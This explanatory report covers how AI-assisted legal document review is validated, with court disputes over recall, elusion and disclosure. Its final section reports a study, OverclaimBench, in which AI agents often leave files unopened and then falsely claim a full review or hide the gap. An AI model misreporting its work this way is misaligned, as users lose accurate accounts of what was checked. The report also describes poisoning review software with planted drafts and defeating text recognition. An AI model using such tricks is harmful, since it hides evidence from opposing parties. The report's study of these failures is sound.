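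In the earlier example, the search found 32,000 relevant documents and missed 8,000, a true recall of 80%. Suppose the labeller never marks an irrelevant document as relevant, but recognises only 80% of the relevant documents that the search found and 40% of those it missed. Estimated recall is then 89%. If the labeller recognises none of the missed documents, estimated recall is 100%. Correcting for the labeller's average sensitivity does not help, because it multiplies both counts by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

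Shared mistakes may partly explain why the human team's elusion test in the Redgrave experiment produced such a high recall estimate. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the continuous-learning software trains on that decision and learns to exclude similar documents. A labeller with the same misunderstanding would then also label those documents irrelevant. But the test also left out the documents that reviewers had rejected, so the result does not show how much shared mistakes contributed.

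The evidence on language models is indirect. On the questions with images, GPT-5.5 approved about 40% of the other models' wrong answers. Choi and colleagues did not establish whether it had made the same mistakes itself or was too lenient. They did not let models judge their own answers, but they cite earlier research showing that models tend to favour their own output. None of this measures how often two models overlook the same relevant documents, so the size of the problem in document review remains uncertain.

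If the same model searches the documents and labels the sample using the same instructions, it will mostly repeat its original decisions, and estimated recall will be close to 100% whatever the true figure. A different model may have different weaknesses, but that assumption needs testing.

To test how well the model recognises relevant documents in the excluded set, people have to label documents from that set. If 1% of the set is relevant, they would have to label about 10,000 documents to find 100 relevant ones. With those labels, they could estimate the number of missed documents to within about 20% without using the model.

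## How the parties negotiate and dispute validation

The federal rules do not specify who should label a validation sample, how many documents it should contain, or what recall is high enough. The two sides usually settle these questions in an ESI protocol, which is the agreed or court-ordered rules for searching and producing electronically stored information. If they cannot agree, a judge or special master decides. Disputes can arise before the search, during it, or after the documents arrive. A requesting party tends to get more of what it asks for if it asks early.

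### An agreement with numbers in it

In *James v. Cerebras*, a group of authors accuse Cerebras, best known for its AI chips, of training language models on pirated books. In July 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the Northern District of California approved a protocol the two sides had negotiated. It has separate rules for keyword searches, technology-assisted review (TAR) and newer forms of AI, such as large language models. The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger wrote in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that she had not seen parties agree to anything like it before.

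A party that uses AI to decide which documents to produce has to disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs
- how the party chose the documents for the model to review, including any earlier filtering
- every prompt, and any change to a prompt within three business days
- the score thresholds, and how many documents fell into each category
- the results of validation.

For validation, the party samples the documents that the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, which means labelling about 2,400 documents if the excluded set is large. The party reports prevalence, recall, precision and the elusion rate. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* says the elusion rate is expected to be 3% or less, while Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* quotes stricter wording, that the rate "shall not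 exceed 3%". According to Twigger, if the rate is higher, the parties must discuss the problem and take corrective measures. The producing party does not automatically have to start over.

Sampling error makes the 3% limit inexact. Near that rate, a sample of 2,401 has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the parties only compare the sample's rate with the limit, a review with a true elusion rate of 3.5% will pass about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 2.7% will exceed the limit about one time in six. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, the party would need a sample rate of about 2.4% or less. A low elusion rate also does not guarantee high recall, so the required recall figure may be more useful than the limit.

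The protocol also covers "layering", where a party filters documents by keyword before software reviews those that remain. Because each stage can miss responsive documents, a party that plans to use layering must disclose this first, compare the number of documents found with and without it, and let its opponent sample the excluded documents.

Twigger would not have agreed to these terms, which go well beyond the federal rules. Two courts had recently protected litigants' prompts as work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit and can usually keep from the other side. Under the *Cerebras* protocol, a party can withhold a genuinely proprietary prompt, but it must list the prompt in a log and let the opposing lawyers inspect it.

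Twigger's best guess is that Cerebras's lawyers were trying to avoid a long series of court fights. Some of them also represent OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where OpenAI lost most of its disputes over disclosure. But a margin of error of two percentage points takes about six times as many labels as a margin of five, and Twigger thinks only well-funded parties could meet all the requirements.

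### When a judge has to write the terms

Illman had faced some of the same questions two years earlier in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where the parties disputed whether recall or elusion was the right measure and how precise the sample should be. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' version requires labeling 3,383 documents and OpenAI's requires 385.

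Illman adopted neither proposal. According to the law firm Sidley, he ordered each side to take reasonable steps to validate its review, and to disclose its method and how it had chosen its confidence level. The producing party also had to disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of responsive documents in the collection that its whole process had identified. The plaintiffs were therefore entitled to a recall figure, but the order set no minimum recall or sample size.

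He also ordered the parties to disclose their search terms, but would not give the requesting party a say in choosing them because he expected delays and further disputes. When the plaintiffs proposed additional terms in 2025, he refused again. *Judicial Limits, Search Terms, and eDiscovery* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) presents that ruling as a warning against reopening questions that a judge has already decided.

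In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of visual artists sued five companies that had made or used an AI image generator. The companies' draft protocol did not mention validation, and the artists' draft said only that the parties would discuss it. In the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), the magistrate judge decided that the protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures" and added terms much like those in *Tremblay*. After reviewing a production, the requesting party could ask how it had been validated, and the producing party would have to disclose its end-to-end recall.

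The parties in *Andersen* also disagreed about how widely to search. The artists wanted each party to search the files of 24 people, while the companies proposed no more than five. The judge let each requesting party ask for up to 12. The companies also wanted to limit search terms to five per person, the artists wanted no limit, and the judge set the limit at 15. These limits can matter more than the size of the validation sample, because end-to-end recall covers only the documents that a party collects. If a thirteenth employee has the most damaging emails and nobody collects them, the recall figure will not change.

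### A look at the training decisions

During a review, the requesting party may want to see how the other side's reviewers are labelling documents, since TAR software learns from those labels. The Sedona Conference describes two cases, *Biomet* in 2013 and *Aurora* in 2015, in which judges held that they had no power to order a party to hand over irrelevant training documents, because discovery covers only relevant ones. Both judges still encouraged the producing party to cooperate.

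The judge in *Winfield et al v. City Of New York* (2017) took a middle course. The plaintiffs, who were challenging the city's policy of giving local residents preference in some affordable-housing lotteries, believed the city's reviewers were wrongly marking documents as non-responsive. The city claimed work-product protection and relied on Sedona Principle 6, which favours the producing party's own choice of method. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of Important New Case on Predictive Coding* (2017) mocks the first defence as a "secrecy cloak" and the second as old.

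Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker read the city's account of its training process without letting the plaintiffs see it. According to CloudNine's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff’s Contentions that Defendant’s TAR Process is Defective*, she found no evidence of gross negligence or unreasonableness. But she ordered the city to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that it had marked non-responsive, along with specific documents whose labels the parties disputed. In her view, judges should not act as "super-managers" of a party's review without good cause, but the large number of documents collected, the low share that reviewers had found responsive, and the plaintiffs' examples of apparent mistakes justified a limited check.

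The plaintiffs eventually got more than the sample. After further negotiations and several conferences with the judge, the city agreed to extend its TAR training and produce any additional responsive documents it found, according to a 2018 order in *Winfield et al v. City Of New York*. This shows that a dispute about labels can lead to a better search without a ruling that the first one was defective, although it doesn't prove that the original training was poor.

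*FTC v. Uber* raised a similar problem in July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission accuses Uber of enrolling customers in a paid subscription without their consent, and the two sides had already fought over slow production. In March, the FTC complained that Uber had produced only 72 documents (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*). In June, a magistrate judge said Uber had been in "nonstop violation" of a deadline for producing data (Atkins, 2026, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*).

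Uber then produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished. The FTC worked out that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that the 25% figure left out workplace chat messages from Slack, and that Uber would probably produce about 156,000 documents in total. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court*, the FTC asked the judge to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% and to order a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive.

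Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to change the target because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away, so his ruling does not establish that 75% is enough.

Hixson granted the second request and ordered a sample of 300 documents. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents as responsive. Uber thought the rate was low because the search terms were broad, while the FTC thought the reviewers were interpreting its requests too narrowly. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He noted that some parties exchange training documents and validation results, but that the FTC had no such insight into Uber's review.

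Uber argued that the labels were work product and cited *Winfield*. Hixson pointed out that the judge in *Winfield* had ordered what the FTC wanted. He added that if the non-responsive documents revealed the lawyers' thinking, the responsive ones would too, and no party would ever have to produce anything.

The sample of documents marked non-responsive was probably more useful to the FTC than a higher recall target. Suppose that 15% of all documents should have counted as responsive, but only 10% did, and the software learned to exclude the other 5%. A reported recall of 75% would then mean a true recall of 50%, and raising the target to 85% would increase true recall only to 57%. About one in 18 of the documents marked non-responsive would be wrong, so a sample of 300 should contain about 17 mistakes. That is enough to reveal the problem if the two sides can agree on what the FTC had asked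 for.

Uber wanted to draw the 300-document sample from the software's final output, but Hixson chose the first set of training documents, partly because Uber could provide it three days before the deadline. The sample would therefore test the reviewers' early decisions and not the finished search, which can miss responsive documents even when the software has been trained well.

### After the search

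Some requesting parties can inspect the excluded documents themselves. In the 2020 *Valsartan* litigation over blood-pressure drugs, a manufacturer used TAR without giving the timely notice its protocol required. The judge imposed a TAR protocol that the manufacturer had negotiated but refused to accept in full. The protocol let the plaintiffs choose 5,000 documents that the software had classed as non-responsive and review them at the end. The plaintiffs could check where they suspected gaps, but they could not use hand-picked documents to produce an estimate for the whole search.

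Judges rarely have time to supervise several rounds of sampling and correction, so in large cases they may appoint a special master to hear the technical arguments and recommend a decision, which the judge can adopt or change. In 2021, the judge in the *Diisocyanates* antitrust case adopted a special master's report that rejected the defendants' validation plan. The judge called the report a "roadmap" and let the defendants design a better plan without adopting the plaintiffs' search terms or TAR method. In 2022, the special master ordered some defendants to review more documents because their decision to stop had been unreasonable.

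### When a judge refuses: Schulte v. LinkedIn

Judges generally disfavour "discovery on discovery", their term for questions about how an opponent searched its files. In *Kaye* (2020), the judge held that a requesting party has no initial right to examine how the other side produced its documents. In *Entrata* (2018), the requesting party waited until the last day for gathering facts before demanding details of its opponent's technology-assisted review (TAR) process. It could not identify anything missing, and two judges in turn refused the request.

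*Schulte v. LinkedIn* applied this approach to generative AI in July 2026. LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolising its market. On May 15, LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings and said it would review the resulting documents with Relativity aiR, a tool built on a large language model. After the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that the tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category.

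The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run Relativity aiR on all the files of 19 people. They also wanted elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of these requests. Her reasons, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), were that the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, and that processing all 19 people's files would be expensive, since two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides could not agree.

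Beeler gave two reasons for withholding the metrics. First, the parties' existing protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use TAR, and she treated Relativity aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". Second, the plaintiffs had to identify a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's production. They had pointed only to the number of documents the tool would review, 204,444, which she held was not enough.

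In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) and a colleague at the law firm DLA Piper call the order the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. They note that the plaintiffs never challenged that use, and the order does not bind other judges, so it is narrower than some headlines suggest. Peck still considers recall, precision and elusion important for a party that may have to defend its review.

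Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that Beeler was right to treat the tool as TAR, because lawyers still have to define the task, apply the software and validate the result. That is a good argument for validating it like other TAR, but the comparison works less well for disclosure. In *Winfield* and *Uber*, the requesting party could examine a sample of training labels. LinkedIn's tool had no training labels, and the closest equivalent is the prompt, which lawyers have a stronger claim to keep secret.

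*You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), published by Minerva26, the company that Twigger runs, notes that the *Schulte* plaintiffs asked for nearly the same information that the *Cerebras* parties agreed to share. But the *Schulte* parties had negotiated their protocol in 2023 without AI review in mind, and the plaintiffs did not try to amend it. The article concludes that a party must secure the right to such information by agreement at the start. *Tremblay* and *Andersen* suggest that agreement is not always necessary. The plaintiffs in those cases obtained a right to receive recall figures without their opponents' agreement because they asked while the judge was still settling the protocol.

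### Is the rule circular?

Under *Schulte*, a requesting party must show that documents are missing before it can see the estimate of how many. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. If a search misses 40% of the responsive documents, and the missed ones are scattered across many people and subjects, the production may have no visible gap.

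Hixson's order in *Uber*, issued a day after Beeler's was filed, is hard to reconcile with hers. The FTC's evidence also consisted largely of suspicious numbers, yet Hixson concluded that the dispute could not be resolved without data. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the protocol in *Schulte* may explain the difference. The requests also differed, since the FTC wanted 300 documents to test a particular explanation for a low rate, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted general statistics.

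A requesting party can sometimes find a gap in a production without any metrics. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and looking for missing people or email threads. In a 2022 dispute in the *Broiler Chicken* litigation, a company outside the lawsuit had produced few emails, but the defendants' productions contained many more involving that company. The judge ordered the company to explain how it had filtered its documents. This approach needs a second source, however, and an employee suing a former employer may have no other copy of the managers' messages to one another.

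Cost is a better reason to refuse some requests than others. Running the AI tool on several terabytes would have been expensive, but LinkedIn was already having people check samples, and Berman and colleagues note that the plaintiffs were in effect asking for the results. Sharing existing figures costs little, though the parties may spend more if they go on to argue about the sample size and every doubtful label. Peck warned in *Rio Tinto* that parties would avoid TAR if it faced a higher standard. That is a weaker objection to the *Andersen* terms because they apply to every review method, including keywords and human reading.

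Work-product protection is a stronger defence for withholding prompts than for withholding results, because a prompt might reveal which facts a lawyer considers dangerous, while a recall figure of 72% reveals almost nothing about strategy. Berman and colleagues compare a detailed prompt to the instructions that lawyers write for human reviewers, which courts generally protect, but they consider the question open for AI.

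The producing party can also argue that it has the right to choose its method. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, see *Schulte* as an application of this principle, under which judges do not second-guess a reasonable process without concrete evidence that it failed. But a party can choose its method and still report how well that method worked. In *Andersen*, the judge decided that merely disclosing details of a search did not conflict with the producing party's right to choose it.

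Together, these replies justify protecting a lawyer's instructions and refusing open-ended inquiries into an opponent's process. They are a much weaker justification for withholding a recall estimate that the producing party has already calculated. Judges could reduce the circularity by requiring every protocol to include that estimate, and by requiring proof of a specific deficiency only for more intrusive requests.

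### What bargaining settles

The parties can use a formula to estimate recall from labels, but not to decide whose files to search or what the requesting party meant by its request. Those questions involve competing interests and may have several reasonable answers. In *Andersen*, the figure of 12 people came from the judge's view that 24 might be excessive and five was too few, rather than from a calculation.

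Negotiation also brings in someone with a reason to find mistakes. A producing party that labels its own sample may never question how it interpreted the request. When Uber had to show 300 rejected documents to the FTC, an opponent with a different interpretation could examine each one. A larger sample labelled by Uber's reviewers would have produced a more precise estimate, but it would not have tested whether their interpretation was right.

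The parties can also decide in advance what happens after a bad result. In *Cerebras*, an elusion rate above 3% leads to discussion and correction, so the two sides can consider what kind of documents the search missed and whether finding more would be worth the cost.

These advantages depend on bargaining power. Both parties in *Cerebras* had experienced lawyers, and defence lawyers had already seen the cost of fighting over disclosure. A plaintiff with few documents and little money has less to offer in exchange for access, and may need a judge to impose the terms. Agreement also does not guarantee a complete search, because even equal parties can choose a poor test, such as an elusion ceiling with no minimum recall.

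## How a review can pass validation and still miss important documents

Reaching a minimum recall does not guarantee a good search. The recall figure depends on which documents the party counts, how it interprets the request and when it stops searching. Recall also weights every responsive document equally, so a party can draw a large random sample, reach the agreed recall and still leave out the documents its opponent most needs.

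### Filtering before the review

Many parties use keywords to shrink the collection before they apply technology-assisted review (TAR). Suppose a collection contains 10,000 responsive documents. The keywords keep 8,000 of them, and the review finds 78% of those, or 6,240, so overall recall is 62%. But if the party samples only the documents that matched the keywords, it will report recall of 78%. To reach 75% overall, the review would have to find 94% of the responsive documents that the keywords kept.

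As special master in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, Francis (2021) had to rule on such a plan. Five chemical makers accused of conspiring to restrict supply and raise prices had collected more than ten million documents. They planned to apply search terms, then use TAR until they reached an estimated recall of 70%, measured only on the documents that matched the terms. Maura Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, gave an example in which the search terms keep 70,000 of 100,000 responsive documents and TAR finds 49,000 of those. The company would report 70% recall after finding only 49% of the responsive documents. Francis agreed that measuring the TAR stage alone would be "plainly unreasonable". At the hearing, the companies said for the first time that they had meant to count the documents removed by search terms as well.

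Francis also objected that nobody had properly tested the search terms. The companies' terms matched 29% to 55% of their documents, depending on the company, while the plaintiffs' terms matched 67% to 87%. The companies said the broader terms would cost too much, but they had not checked how many responsive documents their own terms would miss. Their only test used documents they had already selected as responsive and given to the Justice Department. Francis added that a broad filter is less expensive than it looks when software ranks the results, because most irrelevant documents rank low and nobody reads them. He accepted that these documents still increase storage costs and can make the software harder to train.

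Judges disagree about whether a party may filter documents before applying TAR. The Sedona Conference sees a trend towards allowing it, but notes that the judge in *FCA v. Cummins* (2017) preferred that the parties apply TAR to everything first. In the *Allergan* breast-implant litigation (2022), the judge refused to let the defendants filter first because they had not shown that the alternative was too burdensome and the two sides had not agreed on TAR.

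A party that does filter can sample the documents it removed. The *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), from the AI policy group The Future Society and the engineering association IEEE, calls for this before the review begins, when the search terms are still easy to change. The party labels 400 documents that the terms kept and 6,000 that they removed. The filter passes this part of the test if the estimated number of responsive documents removed is at most 10% of the number of responsive documents kept. The filter in Grossman's example would fail, since 30,000 is 43% of 70,000.

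The protocol tests the review separately, using 400 documents that the review found and 3,400 that it did not, and treats a recall of 75% as reasonable. This second test covers only documents that passed the filter, so the requesting party must multiply the two results to get overall recall. If the filter barely passes, it keeps about 91% of the responsive documents, and a review that also barely passes brings overall recall down to 68%. The two tests together require 10,200 labels. At 20 to 25 documents an hour, the labeling takes 400 to 500 hours, which is reasonable for a collection of ten million documents but not for a small case.

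### Averages that hide a missed group

Overall recall can also hide a group of documents that the review mostly missed. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022), a Stanford study of how TAR can go wrong by accident or design, gives an example with 800 responsive technical reports and 200 responsive emails. A review that finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails has an overall recall of 75%, but its recall is 87.5% for reports and only 25% for emails.

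The same can happen with one author, language or file type. The smaller the group, the less it affects overall recall. If 5% of the responsive documents are in Portuguese and the review finds none of them but 80% of the rest, overall recall is still 76%. Some files may not enter the calculation. The companies in *Diisocyanates* planned to remove items that their software could not handle, such as audio files, before measuring recall.

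Software can miss items in a group because it has seen few examples of them, or because it has learned to rely on a feature they lack. Guha and colleagues cite research on software for classifying chest X-rays that often failed on images without a chest drain, probably because it had learned to associate this treatment tube with the disease. They think TAR could fail similarly when a party trains one model to answer several requests at once. But they also cite a 2015 simulation in which Grossman and Cormack found that continuous learning reached high recall on every part of a topic. So the danger is plausible, but there is only weak evidence for it in legal review.

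Near-identical documents can distort the average in the other direction. In *Epic v. Apple*, the plaintiffs complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. They argued that Apple could report a recall above 75% after finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. Their arithmetic is right if everything Apple produced was responsive. Apple would then have found all 2.2 million emails and 1.6 million of about 2.8 million other responsive documents, for an overall recall of 76%.

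The best solution is to measure recall separately for each important group, or stratum, but this takes many more labels. To estimate a recall of about 75% to within ten percentage points, a party needs about 72 responsive documents from each group. If 1% of a group's documents are responsive, the party has to label about 7,200 documents to find them, or about 36,000 for five such groups. Guha and colleagues accept that this may be impractical when responsive documents are rare.

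Someone also has to decide which groups to measure, and the requesting party may not know, for example, that a Portuguese-speaking office exists. Guha and colleagues suggest using software to cluster the documents by similarity and reporting recall for each cluster. This could reveal an unexpected gap, but a cluster may not correspond to anything that matters in the case. Measuring more groups also makes it more likely that one will show low recall by chance.

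### A narrow reading of the request

Separate figures do not help if the reviewers and the people who label the validation sample both read the request too narrowly. One dispute in *Diisocyanates* shows how this might happen. The companies wanted the search term "in person" to count only when a document also named a competitor. Francis pointed out that an employee is at least as likely to write about meeting "Joe" in person as about meeting a named company, especially in a case about a secret agreement.

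Suppose a company has 10,000 emails about meetings with competitors, and 4,000 of them use only first names. Its reviewers and labellers follow the same rule, which counts those 4,000 as irrelevant. If the review finds 4,800 of the other 6,000, estimated recall is 80%, but recall across all 10,000 is 48%. As in *Uber*, a larger sample would not reveal the problem. Blind labelling would not reveal it either, because it hides the reviewers' decisions from the labellers but does not change the rule they follow.

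An overly broad reading of the request can also raise recall. Suppose 1,000 documents answer the request and the review finds 300 of them. The party also counts 9,000 marginal documents as responsive, and the review finds 8,000 of those. The party can then report a recall of 83%, although the review found only 30% of the documents that matter.

The requesting party can discover a narrow reading by looking at documents that the producing party marked as not responsive, as the judges in *Winfield* and *Uber* allowed. Reading 300 of them takes only 12 to 15 hours. The bigger drawback is that the producing party has to reveal irrelevant business documents, and the two sides may then argue over each one. It is easier to raise the issue before the review. Under the protocol from The Future Society and IEEE, the requesting party may supply up to 500 example documents, with its view of whether each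 is responsive. The producing party does not have to use them, but it must say whether it did.

In *Diisocyanates*, the plaintiffs wanted the validation to include documents that reviewers had read and rejected. Francis thought this went too far, partly because courts had generally not required it. He suggested that a court could allow for reviewers' mistakes by expecting a recall of, say, 72% or 75% instead of 70%. That small increase may make up for occasional errors, but not for a definition that excludes 40% of the responsive documents.

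### Choosing where to stop and what to report

A party that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. In Grossman's example, recall is 70% or 49%, depending on whether the party counts documents removed by the search terms. By the plaintiffs' figures in *Epic*, recall could be 76% or 57%, depending on whether Apple counted the automatic emails. Both numbers in each pair are correct, but they measure recall over different sets of documents.

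The party has similar freedom in choosing when to stop. It can keep checking recall until a sample happens to meet the target, or stop as soon as actual recall reaches 75%, even if the next batch looks likely to contain damaging documents.

The parties can limit this freedom by fixing the formula, the sample and the stopping rule in advance, but a fixed rule may fit the case badly. The *Diisocyanates* plaintiffs proposed that each company continue reviewing until no more than 5% to 10% of the documents in its last two batches were responsive and none of those were new or more than marginally relevant. Francis called such rigid criteria arbitrary. Stopping could be reasonable even above 10% if the last batches contained mostly invoices that were technically responsive but of little use, but the company should continue if they contained "hot" documents.

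His approach makes better use of what the reviewers have seen, but it leaves more to argue about afterwards. A sensible compromise is to fix the formula and the set of documents it covers, but leave some discretion over when to stop. The parties can agree on the formula and the set without knowing what the search will find. Even a clear formula may not prevent a dispute. The protocol in *Epic* already said that a large set of duplicates or automatically generated documents should not count towards recall.

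### One decisive document among thousands

A memo that could decide the case counts the same toward recall as one copy of a newsletter. In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, Qualcomm sued for patent infringement, and Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had given up its rights by taking part in an industry standards group, the Joint Video Team. Qualcomm denied taking part. The trial revealed that Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 emails sent from the group's mailing list to a Qualcomm employee. Later searches found thousands more relevant documents. The court sanctioned Qualcomm's lawyers, though it later reversed the sanctions for other reasons.

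Qualcomm had not used TAR, but Guha and colleagues use the case to show that missing important documents may barely lower recall. They imagine one request that covers 100,000 responsive patent documents and another that covers only the 21 emails. If recall is calculated across both requests together, missing all 21 emails lowers it by about 0.02 percentage points.

One answer is to check whether the documents in the validation sample that the search missed are important, as in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. Under the protocol from The Future Society and IEEE, a single missed document that could help decide the case and adds something new suggests that the search needs more work, whatever its recall. The check takes little extra work because the sample is already labelled. In *Diisocyanates*, such a check generally supported the companies, since the missed documents resembled ones they had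 already found.

But a reassuring result is weak evidence about very rare documents. If the 21 emails were among 800,000 excluded documents, a random sample of 3,400 would have only a 9% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the party would have to label about 106,000 documents. The special master in *Diisocyanates* acknowledged in 2022 that recall alone was "of limited utility" for judging a search for rare documents, according to The Sedona Conference.

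A targeted search is more useful here. Broadcom exposed the missing emails through search terms and by questioning witnesses. Under the model protocol, a requesting party may supply 500 example documents, which can serve a similar purpose, and the protocol's commentary recommends choosing types that are important but rare. Both methods take far less work than producing 106,000 labels, but they work only if the requesting party has some idea of what to look for.

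### What a party could do on purpose

Guha and colleagues describe many ways to exploit these weaknesses deliberately, but demonstrated only two, both on a small scale. In one, they simulated stopping too early. They hid two documents about the Joint Video Team among 1,329 irrelevant messages and gave the software one of them as its starting example. In each round, the software chose one document for labelling. Until about the 400th round, it classified the other relevant document, a set of meeting notes, as irrelevant with high confidence.

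A party that stopped before then would have missed the notes. But it would have found only one of the two relevant documents, for a recall of 50%, so the simulation does not show a bad review passing a 70% target. Guha and colleagues also warn that their model was very simple and that other software might behave differently.

In their other demonstration, on scanned documents, they saved an email as a heavily compressed image and ran it through text-recognition software, which dropped an entire line. After they altered a few pixels, the software missed almost every mention of the Joint Video Team. A review that relied on the extracted text could then overlook the email, although a person who saw the image in a validation sample could still label it correctly.

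The other scenarios rest on argument, not experiments on legal review. A party might combine a broad request with a narrow one so that the software misses documents responsive to the narrow one, or mark marginal documents as responsive to raise recall. An employee who expected a lawsuit might save thousands of irrelevant drafts containing a key phrase so that the software learned to ignore the phrase. Researchers have manipulated other language software with planted training examples, but Guha and colleagues did not test this on TAR. A party could also mislabel the validation sample, and its opponent could discover this only by seeing the documents.

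The *Domestic Airline* antitrust case has been cited as a partial real-life parallel for inflated recall. The defendant reported a precision of 58%, but only about 17% of the 3.5 million documents it produced were responsive. According to The Sedona Conference, the defendant admitted an error in its figures, and its recall was actually 97%, not the 85% it had reported. The case shows that a party can bury its opponent in irrelevant documents after a validation mistake, but not that the defendant used a high recall figure to hide anything.

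Courts can punish a party that deliberately alters documents. But Guha and colleagues think parties would often escape punishment for stopping early, combining requests or reporting only an overall recall figure, because each can be a reasonable choice. They had no data on how often parties abuse these choices. They expect many attempts to hide documents this way to fail, since an opponent may find the missing documents through witnesses or other searches.

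As a safeguard, they suggest giving an independent expert confidential access to the software and the documents. The expert could look for neglected groups of documents and odd training choices without showing irrelevant files to the other side, but someone would have to pay for the work. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to require the producing party to make a good-faith effort to use software that resists these problems. But the requesting party would have little way to check this without access to the system.

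## How often AI agents leave work undone without saying so

Several groups of researchers measured in 2026 how often agents leave work unfinished and whether their reports mention it.

An agent may fail to finish because it cannot do the work, or because it stops when it could have continued. Not reporting the unfinished work is a separate failure and may need a separate remedy.

### Files that the agent never opened

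Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test agents on work they are able to finish. It has five tasks, each with 100 to 519 files. Three are reviews of computer code, such as a security audit of a billing service. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from its backlog. Each collection is small enough for all eight commercial models to take in at once. Those eight models and four open-weight ones attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

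To find out which files an agent opened, the researchers list the lines in each file that appear in no other file, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. They then search for those lines in everything the agent's tools returned to it. A file counts as opened if at least one of its unique lines appears there, so seeing only the file's name is not enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the agent's final report alongside the list of unopened files and decides whether the agent admitted leaving files unopened, did not mention it, or claimed to have read everything.

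Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a full review (409 runs) or did not mention the unopened files (213 runs). The table shows the number of runs for each model, out of 40 for Gemini and 100 for the others.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
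|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
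| Qwen3.8 27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

The models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap, it either disclosed the gap or made a false claim. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap. Each agent's prompt included a direct question about how it had scoped its review, so an agent that did not mention a gap had left that question unanswered. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose a gap.

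An agent that leaves a file unopened is not always at fault, because a targeted search can be a sensible way to write the one-page brief these agents were assigned. But the user still needs to know that the agent searched selectively, especially if the brief says that nothing else is wrong.

These rates do not describe everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

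### What the agents missed

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection to test whether agents missed more of them when they left files unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Some of the difference may be due to the tasks, since agents opened more of the files in some tasks than in others, and the defects in the proofs were generally harder to detect.

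Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Most of the misses in unfinished reviews therefore seem to have happened because agents hadn't read all the relevant lines, not because they couldn't recognise the defects.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, at 76.8%. An honest report gave the user a reason to check the work, but it did not mean the work was good.

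In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent still saw less than half of the lines. An agent may also overlook a defect in text it has seen. A model given a single defective proof sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In some of these cases, the model reported that it had checked the argument line by line. A record of opened files would not reveal this kind of mistake.

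### Delegating the work to other agents

Some agents can pass parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and combine the results. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

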